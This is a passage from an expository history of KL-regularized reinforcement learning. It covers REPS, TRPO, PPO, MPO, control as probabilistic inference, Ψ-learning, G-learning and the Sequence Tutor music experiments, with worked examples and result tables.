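Peters and colleagues first compared REPS with ordinary and natural policy gradients on three toy problems, averaging over 150 learning runs. The first had two states, like Kakade's example. The second was a chain of five states in which one action returned the system to the start for 2 points and the other moved it forward, with no reward until the last state, which gave 10 points. The third joined two such chains at their starting state, with 10 points at the end of one and 5 at the end of the other. A policy could converge on a small, immediate reward before it reached the larger one.

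The natural gradient beat the ordinary gradient, and REPS performed best on all three problems. The researchers tuned the settings of the gradient methods for maximum performance, which makes the comparison fairer. But they also made the double chain harder for methods that take small steps, to show the advantage of REPS.

Peters and colleagues then tested REPS on the mountain-car problem, a standard test in which an underpowered car must climb out of a valley. REPS learned significantly faster than SARSA, an established method that estimates action values, when both used the same features. Peters and colleagues attributed this partly to better value estimation and partly to multiplying by the previous policy, which eliminates bad actions more quickly.

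The last experiment simulated robot table tennis. For each incoming ball, a network chose among a large set of ready-made strokes. The reward was 1 for a successful hit and 0 for a miss. When the starting policy succeeded about 24% of the time, learning could converge prematurely at a success rate of about 39%. With a better starting policy, the success rate reached as high as about 59%. Peters and colleagues concluded that REPS appears sensitive to its starting policy.

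The stall at 39% is the premature convergence that REPS was supposed to prevent. Bounding each update limits the loss from that update, but losses still add up over many updates. A stroke that the starting policy rarely chooses also produces few samples, so the algorithm has little evidence for choosing it more often. The 59% figure is the best result rather than a typical one, so the comparison doesn't show how much a better start usually helps. Van Hoof and colleagues later used a version of REPS to train a physical robot to swing up a pendulum from camera images.

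### A reference that moves with the policy

Suppose two actions have rewards of 1 and 0 and start with equal probability. One update at η = 1 raises the probability of the better action to e/(e + 1) ≈ 0.73. Solving the problem again with the same reference gives the same answer, but if each new policy becomes the next reference, every update multiplies the odds of the better action by e.

| Updates | Fixed reference, η = 1 | Moving reference, η = 1 | Moving reference, ε = 0.11 |
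|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.73 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

As long as the rewards and η stay the same, k updates from a moving reference give

π_k(a) ∝ π₀(a) exp(k r(a)/η),

which is the result of a single update from the original reference with a temperature of η/k. Repeating the update thus has the same effect as steadily lowering the penalty for leaving π₀. Each step from 0.73 to 0.88 to 0.95 covers less KL divergence than the one before.

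With a constant bound, the policy converges even faster. After two updates the better action has probability 0.92, and a policy that always chooses it has a KL divergence of only log(1/0.92), or about 0.09 nats, from the current one. This is within a bound of 0.11, so the third update permanently eliminates the other action.

Losing the original reference this way is deliberate. van Hoof and colleagues usually start from a broad, uninformed policy and expect it to converge slowly on deterministic, reward-maximizing behavior. Letting the reference change makes sense when the starting policy is little more than a way to explore, but a fixed reference is more suitable when that policy has behavior worth keeping. Researchers faced this choice again when they trained language models to reason.

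### Trust regions for neural networks

Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (TRPO), gave another reason to limit each update. They wanted to predict a new policy's performance from data collected under the old one. The exact change in return depends on the advantage of each action (its action value minus the value of the state) in the states that the new policy will visit, but the data come from states that the old policy visited. Using the old states instead gives an estimate, called the surrogate, which is accurate for small policy changes and unreliable for large ones.

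They proved that

return of π_new ≥ surrogate − C max_s KL(π_old‖π_new), where C = 4Aγ/(1 − γ)².

Here A is the largest absolute advantage and γ is the discount factor. The two sides are equal when the policy stays the same, so maximizing the right-hand side cannot reduce the true return. But the theoretical penalty coefficient C is too large to be useful. With A = 1 and γ = 0.99, C is 39,600, which permits only tiny steps.

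Schulman and colleagues found it hard to choose a smaller KL penalty coefficient that worked reliably. TRPO instead maximizes the surrogate under a hard bound on the KL divergence averaged over visited states. Schulman and colleagues set this bound to 0.01 in their robot experiments. The practical method relies on several approximations, so the proof no longer guarantees improvement.

In tests on simulated robots, with five runs per method, TRPO learned to swim, hop and walk. The natural gradient, which differed mainly in using a fixed penalty coefficient, performed well on the swimmer and pole-balancing tasks but could not make the hopper or the walker move forward, even with the best of several step sizes. Because the two methods are otherwise similar, this is fairly direct evidence for the hard bound.

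TRPO also reverses the order of the distributions, putting the old policy first. The divergence is then infinite if the new policy gives zero probability to an action the old policy used. A single update therefore cannot eliminate an action, whereas the third bounded update in the two-action example did. An action can still become very rare over many updates.

### PPO: penalties and clipping

In *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (PPO), Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) aimed for the stability of TRPO with simpler calculations. One version subtracts a KL penalty from the surrogate and adjusts the penalty's coefficient, β, after each update so that the penalty approximately bounds the divergence. β is halved if the measured divergence is less than two thirds of a target, and doubled if it is more than 1.5 times the target.

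The better-known version uses clipping and has no explicit KL term. Let w be an action's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one, and let A now be the estimated advantage of that action. PPO maximizes the average of

min( wA, clip(w, 0.8, 1.2) A ),

where the clip function replaces any value outside the range from 0.8 to 1.2 with the nearest end of the range. Once a good action has become 20% more likely, raising its probability further earns nothing. The minimum ensures that if a good action has become less likely, the objective still counts the full loss.

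Schulman and colleagues compared these limits by running each version three times on seven simulated robot tasks. They scaled the scores on each task so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1.

| Limit on the update | Best setting tried | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | −0.39 |
| Fixed KL penalty | β = 3 | 0.72 |
| Adaptive KL penalty | target of 0.01 nats | 0.74 |
| Clipping | 0.8 to 1.2 | 0.82 |

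Having a limit mattered much more than the choice of limit, although a very bad result on one task accounts for the negative score. The paper repeats the earlier argument that one coefficient rarely suits every problem. On these tasks, however, fixed values of β from 0.3 to 10 all scored between 0.62 and 0.72, and the best nearly matched the adaptive penalty.

Clipping may also be closer to a KL penalty than it appears. Colletti and Holzinger (2026) show in *KLip-PPO* that a KL-based objective with a separate coefficient for each sample produces exactly the same gradient as clipping. The coefficient jumps at the edge of the permitted range. The two objectives produced indistinguishable learning curves on five simulated control tasks.

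Both versions of PPO measure change from the policy that collected the latest data, so neither keeps the policy near its starting point. Researchers who later used PPO to train language models on human preferences added a separate penalty to do this.

### MPO and the return of the exponential update

Abdolmaleki, Springenberg and colleagues (2018), in *Maximum a Posteriori Policy Optimisation* (MPO), adapted the exponential update of REPS to deep neural networks. Each round begins by estimating the action-value function Q of the current policy from stored experience. MPO then reweights the actions in each stored state to form an intermediate distribution,

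q(a|s) ∝ π_k(a|s) exp(Q(s, a)/η).

A hard KL bound determines the coefficient η through a dual function, as in REPS. Abdolmaleki and colleagues used a bound because reward and KL divergence have no common scale, which makes a fixed η hard to choose.

REPS limits the change in the joint distribution of states and actions, whereas MPO uses the distribution of states in the stored data and limits only the change in how the policy chooses actions in each state. MPO can compare several actions in one state without further trials because the Q function can score actions that the robot did not take, but the comparison is only as accurate as those scores.

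The intermediate distribution exists only as weights on sampled actions, so MPO next trains the policy network to make the highly weighted actions more likely. A second KL bound, with the old policy as the first argument, keeps the network from overfitting to the samples. MPO therefore uses the order from REPS to reweight the actions and the order from TRPO to train the network. Abdolmaleki and colleagues report that the method often learned their control tasks about ten times faster than the best existing algorithms, with almost the same settings across tasks. They derived both steps by treating control as an inference problem, in which one assumes that the robot succeeded and infers which actions it most likely took.

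## 2012–2016: Optimal control treated as probabilistic inference

MPO's inference view grew out of earlier work on Todorov's and Kappen's control problems. It uses Bayes' rule, which multiplies the prior probability of each course of events by the probability of success given those events, then rescales the products to sum to one. If the probability of success is proportional to exp(reward/β), this calculation is exponential tilting, with the reference as the prior and the optimal policy as the posterior.

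### A posterior over trajectories

*Optimal control as a graphical model inference problem* (Kappen, Gómez and Opper, 2009; published in *Machine Learning* in 2012) applied this idea to whole trajectories. It covers the same class of problems as Todorov's work.

Todorov had found a KL divergence in the Bellman equation, which links one time step to the next. Kappen and colleagues showed that the total expected cost has the same form. Let p(τ) be the probability of a trajectory τ under the passive dynamics, π(τ) its probability under the controller, and c(τ) its total state cost. Then

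KL(π‖p) + E_π[c] = E_π[ log( π(τ) / ( p(τ) exp(−c(τ)) ) ) ],

which is lowest when π is proportional to the denominator:

π*(τ) = p(τ) exp(−c(τ)) / Z.

The optimal cost is −log Z. In the three-state chain, the passive walks that reach the goal from B in one step contribute 0.184 of the total weight of 0.192. The posterior probability of reaching the goal in one step is therefore 0.184/0.192 ≈ 0.96. The optimal controller moves from B to the goal with the same probability.

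This result lets engineers use approximate inference methods on problems with too many states for the Bellman equation. Kappen and colleagues tested several of these methods on a block-stacking task, in which each move shifts one block to a neighboring position on a ring. An exact method could plan how to rebuild a four-block tower at a different position on a ring of four, but with six positions it needed about 15 gigabytes of memory. Belief propagation, a fast approximate method, found correct plans with four positions but failed to converge on larger rings. The slower cluster variation method found a correct plan in every case they ran.

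Kappen and colleagues' second task was a stag hunt. Hunters on a grid can each catch a hare alone for a small reward, or two can catch a stag together for a larger one. The passive dynamics are a random walk. With two hunters and a penalty coefficient of β = 10, each went after a hare, but at β = 0.1 they cooperated to catch the stag. In larger games the expected cost changed abruptly near β = 1, which the researchers compared to a phase transition. The penalty coefficient can therefore change which goal a policy pursues, as well as how directly it gets there.

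### Why luck breaks the posterior reading

A controller in Todorov's class of problems can change every transition probability, but it incurs a penalty for doing so. Most real controllers only choose an action, and chance determines what happens next. For these controllers, inferring a whole trajectory by assuming that it succeeded can lead to poor actions.

*Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Levine, 2018) presents the standard version of this inference. Each time step has a yes-or-no variable that marks the step as optimal with probability exp(reward), and Levine calculates the probability of each action given that every step was optimal. Rewards can't be positive, because exp(reward) must be a probability, but in a one-step choice, subtracting a constant from every reward can ensure this without changing the action probabilities.

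Suppose a safe action gives a reward of 1, while a gamble gives 5 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise, for an average of 0.5. With β = 1 and a reference policy that chooses each action half the time, Bayes' rule gives the following results.

| Outcome | Prior probability | exp(reward) | Product | Posterior probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe action | 0.50 | 2.72 | 1.36 | 0.15 |
| Gamble wins | 0.05 | 148.41 | 7.42 | 0.80 |
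| Gamble loses | 0.45 | 1.00 | 0.45 | 0.05 |

The posterior probability of the gamble is about 85%. This is a reasonable inference about the past, because someone who did very well probably gambled and won. But the posterior also raises the gamble's chance of winning from 10% to 94%, as if the agent could choose to be lucky. An agent that gambles 85% of the time earns 0.57 on average, less than the 0.75 from following the reference.

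If the penalty applies only to the choice of action, the odds of winning stay at their true value and the agent values the gamble at its average reward of 0.5. The agent then chooses the gamble with probability exp(0.5)/(exp(0.5) + exp(1)), or about 38%, and earns 0.81 on average.

The gamble is worth log(0.1e⁵ + 0.9) ≈ 2.76 if we condition on success, but 0.5 if we penalize only the action. In a longer task, conditioning replaces the average value of the next state, E[V(s′)], with log E[exp(V(s′))]. Levine notes that one very good outcome can dominate this expression even if other likely outcomes are terrible, which makes the agent seek risk.

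When transitions are deterministic, each action leads to only one next state, so both expressions equal V(s′). Text generation is deterministic in this sense, so the problem does not arise in the later Bayesian reading of RLHF.

Noise causes a similar difficulty in continuous spaces. Suppose an object's next position is its current position plus a push chosen by the controller and noise with variance 1, and the cost of ending at position x is x²/2. Tilting the passive distribution by exp(−x²/2) gives a next position with variance 0.5. The controller must choose the push without knowing the noise, so it can shift the average position but cannot reduce the variance. Rawlik, Toussaint and Vijayakumar (2010), in *Approximate Inference and Stochastic Optimal Control*, used a similar example to dispute a claim by Kappen and colleagues that their formula solves such problems in discrete time. The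 objection does not affect Kappen's continuous-time results.

Ito and Kashima (2022) later showed in *Kullback-Leibler control for discrete-time nonlinear systems on continuous spaces* that the formula would essentially require a controller to know the value of each random disturbance before it acts, since otherwise it could not set the transition probabilities of such a system freely.

### Moving the penalty to actions

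Rawlik, Toussaint and Vijayakumar (2012), in *On Stochastic Optimal Control and Reinforcement Learning by Approximate Inference*, kept the system's transition probabilities fixed and optimized only the policy. The probability of a trajectory is the product of the policy's action probabilities and the system's transition probabilities. When one compares the trajectories of a policy π with those of a reference π₀ tilted by exp(reward/β), the transition probabilities appear on both sides and cancel. What remains to be minimized is

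E_π[ Σ_t ( log( π(a_t|s_t) / π₀(a_t|s_t) ) − r_t/β ) ].

Minimizing this expression is the same as maximizing expected total reward minus β times the KL divergence between the action distributions, summed over time steps. The result is the best approximation to the posterior among trajectory distributions that keep the system's true transition probabilities. This kind of restricted approximation is called variational inference, and Levine uses it to correct the risk-seeking behavior.

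The move to actions extends KL control to systems that the controller cannot fully steer, but it gives up Todorov's linear equation when transitions are random. The optimal value now satisfies

exp(V(s)/β) = Σₐ π₀(a|s) exp( ( r(s, a) + E[V(s′)] )/β ),

where the average over next states is inside the exponential. With deterministic transitions, the equation is linear again in exp(V/β).

### Ψ-learning and the previous policy

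To find the policy with the highest expected reward, ignoring the penalty, Rawlik and colleagues solved the penalized problem repeatedly, each time using the latest policy as the reference. The current policy then has no KL penalty and any different policy has a positive one, so a different policy that does at least as well on the penalized objective must earn more reward.

They proved that this process converges to the highest attainable expected reward if the starting policy gives every action some probability. They also proved that, over N rounds, the policies' average reward falls short of any other policy's reward by at most β/N times that other policy's KL divergence from the starting policy. For example, if the starting policy chooses uniformly among 4 actions at each of 10 steps, a deterministic policy has a divergence of 10 log 4 ≈ 13.9 nats from it. With β = 1, the average shortfall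 over 100 rounds is at most 0.14.

Ψ-learning is the version that learns from sampled transitions. It stores a number Ψ(s, a) for each action in each state and defines the policy as

π(a|s) = exp( Ψ(s, a) − Ψ̄(s) ), where Ψ̄(s) = log Σₐ exp(Ψ(s, a)).

After a transition to s′ with reward r, it makes the update

Ψ(s, a) ← Ψ(s, a) + α [ r/β + γΨ̄(s′) − Ψ̄(s) ].

Here α is the learning rate and γ is the discount factor. The term Ψ(s, a) − Ψ̄(s) is the logarithm of the previous policy's probability of taking action a in state s. Kappen's group independently developed dynamic policy programming, an algorithm with the same update.

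A one-step task has two actions, with rewards of 1 and 0. With β = 1, a learning rate of 1 and Ψ starting at zero for both actions, four rounds of updating both give the better action Ψ values of 0.31, 0.69, 0.87 and 0.95, which approach its reward of 1. The worse action's values are −0.69, −1.31, −2.13 and −3.05, and they fall without limit. The better action's probability rises to 0.73, 0.88, 0.95 and 0.98, as it did with the moving reference in the earlier two-action example.

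Rawlik and colleagues compared Ψ-learning with Q-learning on a grid with obstacles, where each move succeeded with probability 0.8. Ψ-learning consistently needed fewer samples to converge, and both methods reached the same final error. Todorov had reported a similar advantage for Z-learning, but only for his restricted class of problems. Ψ-learning achieved it while learning values for state-action pairs, as Q-learning does.

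Rawlik and colleagues also trained a simulated cart to balance a pole. Starting from an uninformed policy, Ψ-learning found a stabilizing policy within 400 episodes, while policy gradient methods did not do so reliably. When a leading natural-gradient method started from the policies Ψ-learning had found, it improved more slowly and ended with a higher cost. The team changed the benchmark's cost function because the original gave uninformed policies little guidance, so their results are not directly comparable with earlier ones.

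Rawlik and colleagues also tested the risk-seeking effect of conditioning on success. They showed that if each posterior over actions becomes the next prior, the process converges to a policy that maximizes β log E[exp(total reward/β)]. In the example above, this policy always gambles unless β exceeds about 3.3. They calculated an approximation to it for the cart, on the harder task of swinging the pole up from a hanging position. At high β, the policy performed about as well as one from a standard control method, but the variance of the cost increased substantially as β fell.

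### G-learning and overestimated values

Fox, Pakman and Tishby (2015), in *Taming the Noise in Reinforcement Learning via Soft Updates*, penalized departures from a reference policy for a different reason, which was to reduce overestimation in Q-learning. Q-learning values the next state by the highest of its estimated action values. When the estimates are noisy, the highest one is often an overestimate. The error then spreads to the states that lead there, and the algorithm has to unlearn it later.

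G-learning replaces the maximum with a soft maximum weighted by the reference. After a transition to s′ with reward r, it moves its estimate G(s, a) toward

r + γβ log Σₐ′ π₀(a′|s′) exp( G(s′, a′)/β ).

The term multiplied by γ is the best penalized value attainable at s′, as in the one-step derivation. It approaches the maximum as β falls to zero and the average under the reference as β grows. The algorithm averages over possible next states outside the logarithm, so it does not treat random outcomes as something the agent can choose.

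Suppose two actions are both worth 0, and the estimate for each is independently 1 too high or 1 too low with equal probability. The larger estimate is 1 in three cases out of four, so it averages 0.5. A soft maximum reduces this overestimate, but it also undervalues the next state when one action really is better.

| Value assigned to the next state | Average when both actions are worth 0 and estimates are noisy | Value when the actions are known to be worth 1 and −1 |
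|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Soft maximum, β = 0.1 | 0.47 | 0.93 |
| Soft maximum, β = 1 | 0.22 | 0.43 |
| Soft maximum, β = 5 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Average under an even reference | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Correct value | 0.00 | 1.00 |

A high β is therefore better early in learning, when the estimates are poor, and a low one later. Fox and colleagues argued that some value of β always makes the two errors cancel, because the target changes continuously from too low to too high as β falls. Their argument doesn't provide a way to find that value. In practice, they set β to 1/(kt) after t updates and chose the constant k using five preliminary runs.

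Unlike Ψ-learning, G-learning keeps its reference policy fixed while β falls. When rewards are known, the policy follows much the same path under either method, because moving the reference also weakens the pull of the original policy. The methods differ when estimates are noisy. In Ψ-learning, an early error lowers an action's stored value and carries over into later references, so the algorithm has to unlearn it. G-learning keeps a separate estimate of every action's value and uses β to control how strongly the policy relies on those estimates.

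Fox and colleagues compared G-learning with Q-learning, Ψ-learning and other methods on an 8 × 8 grid with walls, where an agent could slide to a neighboring square after each move. They used a uniform reference policy and averaged 100 runs of 250,000 updates. Every step cost 1 in one version of the task, and the other two versions added random variation to the costs. In those two, G-learning beat all the others on bias, value error and policy quality. In all three versions, averaging over the reference policy's actions also beat Q-learning at first, but its own error later dominated. This supports their explanation that Q-learning commits too early to a few samples.

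The comparison with Ψ-learning is less conclusive. Fox and colleagues tuned G-learning's schedule for each problem, but the version of Ψ-learning they describe has no adjustable β. The 2012 version does. All the problems were also small enough to store one value per state-action pair.

The last test of G-learning was a walk along a cliff, with a penalty of 1 per step and 5 for a fall. The agent moved at random 10% of the time. Q-learning soon learned the shortest route, along the edge, and sometimes fell while exploring. G-learning avoided the edge better than even Expected-SARSA, which takes the agent's random moves into account. Near the edge, a safe policy must rule out downward moves, so it differs greatly from the uniform reference policy. Farther from the edge, random moves do little harm, so the KL penalty is smaller.

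Fox and colleagues recommend a reference that expresses everything known about the task beforehand and nothing more. For example, a low reference probability for walking into walls marks such moves as usually bad without forbidding them. They warn that a wrong reference can slow learning, and their experiments used only uniform ones. Researchers later adapted both Ψ-learning and G-learning to recurrent networks, with a trained model as the reference.

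### Entropy and the price of information

With a uniform reference over a set of n actions, the KL divergence is

KL(π‖uniform) = log n − H(π),

where H(π) is the entropy of the policy, a measure of how evenly it spreads its probability. Since log n is constant, KL control then amounts to maximizing expected reward plus β times entropy. This is maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, and Levine values it partly as a natural way to explore. He also points out that one can express any other reference through the reward. Adding β log π₀(a|s) to the reward for each action and using an entropy bonus gives the same objective as a KL penalty toward π₀.

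The choice of reference still matters. In the question about the Nile, the original reference at β = 1 gives the three answers probabilities of 0.35, 0.27 and 0.37. A uniform reference gives 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67, because it ignores how often the model gave each answer before. For a model that chooses among 50,000 tokens, staying near a uniform reference means staying near random strings. An entropy bonus can therefore preserve variety, but not what the model has learned about language.

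The KL divergence can also be read as a penalty for processing information. Fox and colleagues called log(π/π₀) the "information cost" of an action and took their penalty from earlier work by Rubin, Shamir and Tishby on trading off value against information. Tishby and Polani, and separately Ortega and Braun, developed related accounts of decision-making under information constraints. In theories of bounded rationality, an agent has limited resources for deciding what to do. Its reference policy is a habit it can follow without further thought, and β is the penalty for each nat of information it uses to depart from that habit.

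If the reference is the agent's average behavior across all states, the average KL divergence equals the mutual information between state and action. This measures how much the agent's choice of action depends on its state, and it is zero for an agent that always does the same thing.

In the choice between the safe action and the gamble, always playing safe would raise the average reward from 0.75 to 1, but at β = 1 it would incur a KL penalty of log 2 ≈ 0.69. Choosing the safe action 62% of the time raises the average reward only to 0.81, but the penalty is just 0.03. If the penalty reflects a real limit on the agent's resources, gambling occasionally is the best use of them and not a mistake.

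This reading is harder to apply to a computer program. KL divergence measures how far the program's choices depart from a default, not how much computation it needs to make them. A program may need more computation to calculate a tilted policy than to pick the action with the highest estimated value.

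## 2016–2017: Sequence Tutor and recurrent models of music and molecules

Todorov took his reference from physics or a random walk, and Fox and colleagues used uniform references in their experiments. In *Tuning Recurrent Neural Networks with Reinforcement Learning*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) instead used a neural network trained on existing songs, so staying near the reference meant writing melodies that resemble real ones. They called the method RL Tuner. *Sequence Tutor* (Jaques, Gu and colleagues, 2017) renamed the method and also applied it to molecules.

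### The limits of data and of hand-written rules

A recurrent neural network (RNN) reads a sequence one item at a time and keeps a running memory of what it has read. RL Tuner starts with the Note RNN, which has learned to predict the next note in single-line melodies. To compose, the network draws a note from its predicted probabilities, takes that note as its next input and repeats.

The Note RNN often got stuck repeating a tone, and 63.3% of its notes belonged to excessively long runs. Its melodies also lacked overall structure. *Tuning Recurrent Networks with Reinforcement Learning*, a 2016 blog post from Google's music-generation project Magenta, compares them to text from a network trained on Wikipedia. That network spelled words correctly but changed topic from sisters to submarines to Tuscany within one paragraph.

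Composition textbooks contain rules against such faults, and a program can check many of these rules. But a melody can obey every rule on a short list and still be dull. Jaques and colleagues did not claim that their list was complete, or even that good music has to follow it. They expected a network trained on the rules alone to find some simple melody that scored well.

Researchers had already combined training on data with training on rewards, mostly for translation. MIXER, a 2015 method, began with ordinary next-word training and gradually switched to reinforcement learning, starting from the end of each sentence. The reward was BLEU, which measures how much a translation overlaps with a human one. A 2016 actor-critic method also started from a trained network, then used BLEU to train a second network that estimated the value of each word.

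Jaques and colleagues objected that these methods used data only to reach a good starting point and then treated the reward as a full description of the task. During reinforcement learning, the objective no longer included anything to preserve what the network had learned from data. This criticism fits MIXER less well, because MIXER kept ordinary training for the earlier part of each sentence. Dzmitry Bahdanau, the first author of the actor-critic paper, later co-authored *Sequence Tutor*.

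### A frozen network as the reference

RL Tuner keeps the knowledge from data in the objective throughout training. It begins with three copies of the trained Note RNN:

- The Q-network learns the value of each possible next note, and its values determine the new policy.
- The target network changes slowly toward the Q-network and estimates the value of later notes. In the music experiments, each update moved its weights 1% of the way.
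- The Reward RNN never changes. It reads the melody as the Q-network composes it and supplies the reference probability π₀(a|s) of each note a after the melody s.

The reward for each note combines this probability with a score r(s, a) from the rules of music theory:

log π₀(a|s) + r(s, a)/β.

The paper writes c for the penalty coefficient β. At β = 0.5, a note with reference probability 0.001 needs about 3.1 more points from the rules than a note with reference probability 0.5 to receive the same total.

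In Todorov's problems, departing from the passive dynamics was the cost of control. Choosing an unlikely note has no comparable cost. Jaques and colleagues instead kept the model near the reference because the reference contained information about music that their rules left out. They wrote that the true reward is unavailable or imperfect in many tasks, so the model should learn mainly from data and use rewards only to correct particular faults.

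A learned reference can also be wrong. The Note RNN learned which notes suit a melody, but it also learned to repeat them, and the penalty encourages both. A physical law holds in every state, but a network's probabilities are reliable only for melodies similar to its training data, so the Reward RNN may score the next note poorly when the new policy produces something unusual. Researchers can, however, improve a learned reference with a larger network or better data.

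### Q-learning without the entropy term

For a sequence of notes, dividing the KL-control objective by β gives

E_π[ Σ_t ( r_t/β + log π₀(a_t|s_t) − log π(a_t|s_t) ) ].

Q-learning with the combined reward maximizes

E_π[ Σ_t ( r_t/β + log π₀(a_t|s_t) ) ].

The missing term, the average of −log π, is the entropy of the new policy. Without it, spreading probability over several good notes has no advantage, so the optimal policy always chooses the note with the highest value. If later rewards are not discounted, this policy produces the most probable sequence under the exponentially tilted distribution instead of sampling from that distribution.

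For the question about the length of the Nile, KL control at β = 1 gives the answers "Long", "About 7000" and "About 6650" probabilities of 0.35, 0.27 and 0.37. The version without entropy always gives the most probable answer, "About 6650". When β rises to 1.1, the KL-control probabilities hardly change, at 0.39, 0.27 and 0.34, but the version without entropy now always gives "Long".

Even when every answer has a reward of zero, this version always outputs "Long", although the reference outputs it only 70% of the time. A bonus for probable answers therefore pulls the policy toward the reference's most probable output rather than keeping it close to the reference distribution.

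### Generalized Ψ-learning and G-learning

The researchers recognized that their first method lacked the entropy term and added two algorithms that include it. All three train a network to match a target value after each note. With s′ for the melody after the new note and γ for the discount factor, the target for Q-learning is

log π₀(a|s) + r/β + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′).

Generalized Ψ-learning replaces the maximum with a soft maximum:

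log π₀(a|s) + r/β + γ log Σₐ′ exp( Ψ(s′, a′) ).

Its policy chooses notes with probability proportional to exp(Ψ(s, a)), so notes with similar values receive similar probabilities.

The original Ψ-learning of Rawlik and colleagues has the same target, but with the previous policy in place of π₀. Because this reference moves, the policy eventually maximizes reward alone. Generalized Ψ-learning keeps the frozen network as its reference, so in the earlier example of two actions with rewards of 1 and 0, the better action's probability stays at 0.73 however long training lasts, instead of approaching 1.

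G-learning leaves the reference out of the stored value and brings it in when calculating the value of the next state:

r/β + γ log Σₐ′ π₀(a′|s′) exp( G(s′, a′) ).

The policy is proportional to π₀(a|s) exp(G(s, a)), so choosing each note requires the frozen network's probabilities. The music experiments kept β constant to preserve the influence of the data, whereas Fox and colleagues had lowered it during training to reduce errors in estimated values.

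Substituting Ψ = log π₀ + G into the equation for Ψ-learning gives

log π₀(a|s) + G(s, a) = log π₀(a|s) + r/β + γ log Σₐ′ π₀(a′|s′) exp( G(s′, a′) ).

The term log π₀(a|s) cancels, leaving the equation for G-learning. With exact values, the two algorithms therefore have the same optimal policy. In practice, any difference in their results comes from how well the networks learn. A Ψ-network has to reproduce the reference probabilities as well as the effect of the rewards, while a G-network learns only the correction.

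### Training on melodies

Jaques and colleagues extracted single-line melodies from 30,000 songs in MIDI format, which records music as notes rather than sound. At each step the network chose among 38 events, two of which represent rests and held notes. The Note RNN had one layer of 100 memory cells and predicted 92% of events correctly on songs outside its training data.

The rules came from a textbook on eighteenth-century counterpoint. They rewarded melodies that stayed in one key, started on its main note (the tonic), moved back after large leaps, and had a single highest and a single lowest note. They also rewarded motifs, defined as bars with at least three different notes, and the repetition of earlier motifs. They penalized repeating a tone more than four times in a row, unless the melody contained a rest or held the note. *Automated composition of Galician Xota* describes a later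 adaptation of RL Tuner to a style of folk music.

The researchers tried several values of β and reported results for β = 0.5 because those melodies sounded best to them. They also set the discount factor to 0.5, and calculated the following statistics from 100,000 melodies per model.

| Measure | Note RNN | Q | Ψ | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes in excessively repeated runs | 63.3% | 0.0% | 0.02% | 0.03% |
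| Notes out of key | 0.1% | 1.0% | 0.6% | 28.7% |
| Melodies starting on the tonic | 0.9% | 28.8% | 28.7% | 0.0% |
| Large leaps resolved | 77.2% | 91.1% | 90.0% | 52.2% |
| Melodies with a single highest note | 64.7% | 56.4% | 59.4% | 37.1% |
| Melodies with a single lowest note | 49.4% | 51.9% | 58.3% | 56.5% |
| Notes in motifs | 5.9% | 75.7% | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Notes in repeated motifs | 0.007% | 0.11% | 0.09% | 0.01% |

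All three algorithms nearly eliminated excessive repetition. The penalty of 100 points per note, at β = 0.5, lowers the logarithm of a note's weight by 200. No reference probability can offset that, so the penalty worked almost as a prohibition. The rise in motifs partly reflects the same improvement, since a bar that repeats one note cannot contain three different notes.

Other rules had weaker effects. A melody earned only 3 points at its end for having a single highest and lowest note, and Jaques and colleagues thought this small reward explained the lack of improvement. The discount factor could also explain it, because it halves the value of a reward for each step of delay, so 3 points at the end of a melody are worth about 0.003 ten steps earlier. Such heavy discounting does little to encourage long-range structure, although the lack of overall structure was one of the original complaints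 about the network's melodies. Repeated motifs, the rewarded feature most directly related to long-range structure, remained extremely rare.

Training also made the melodies worse on one measure. The share of notes out of key rose from 0.1% in the Note RNN's melodies to 0.6% with Ψ-learning, 1.0% with Q-learning and 28.7% with G-learning.

### What the tuned networks kept from the data

To test whether the networks' melodies still resembled the songs they had learned from, Jaques and colleagues trained another copy of the Note RNN on the music-theory rewards alone. They then used the Reward RNN to calculate the average log π₀(a|s) for each model's melodies. For the rewards-only model this average fell to −3.65, or a probability of about 0.026 per note. Choosing one of 38 events at random gives each about the same probability, so they described the model as essentially random with respect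 to the reference.

This description overstates the loss. A player who really chose at random would often pick events to which the reference assigns almost no probability, and their very negative log-probabilities would pull down the average. That average would be below −3.64 unless the reference assigned all 38 events equal probability. The rewards-only model had therefore moved far from the data but had probably kept some of what it learned.

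The Q, Ψ and G models all kept a higher average log probability than the rewards-only model through 3 million training steps, as expected, since their training rewarded them for it. More usefully, they still learned the musical rules, which shows that the network could satisfy much of the reward without abandoning what it had learned from the data. G-learning had the highest average log probability and a slightly lower music-theory reward.

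Average log probability is also an imperfect measure of closeness to the reference because, like the first algorithm, it leaves out entropy. In the Nile example, the reference's own answers have an average log probability of −0.80. A policy that always outputs "Long" scores higher, at −0.36, even though its KL divergence from the reference is 0.36 nats. G-learning's high average therefore doesn't establish that its policy had the smallest divergence.

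This matters in practice because the G model played many notes out of key, while the Note RNN almost never did. A possible explanation is that after a few unusual notes, the Reward RNN assigned high probability to further notes outside the original key. In that case, a policy can score well on each note while producing melodies that the reference would rarely generate from the start.

### The listener test

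Jaques and colleagues also collected 192 ratings from workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, who chose which of two melodies they preferred. The paper reports that each of the four models appeared in 92 comparisons. These figures don't quite agree, because 192 pairs spread evenly over four models would give 96 appearances each.

Listeners preferred all three tuned models to the Note RNN (p < 0.001). They also rated Q and Ψ significantly higher than G, but the difference between Q and Ψ was not significant. The Note RNN was easy to beat because it so often repeated one note. The test did not include the rewards-only model, so it can't show whether keeping the data term made the melodies more pleasant than using the rules alone.

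The music experiment supports the data term more than the entropy term. The rewards-only run shows that the data term preserved something measurable. Adding entropy, which is the difference between Q and Ψ, did not change the statistics or the ratings much. One reason may be that entropy matters mainly when several choices are about equally good, and the rewards were so large compared with β that few notes had similar total scores. The published measures would also miss some of entropy's benefit, because they describe individual melodies and not how much the melodies differ from one another.

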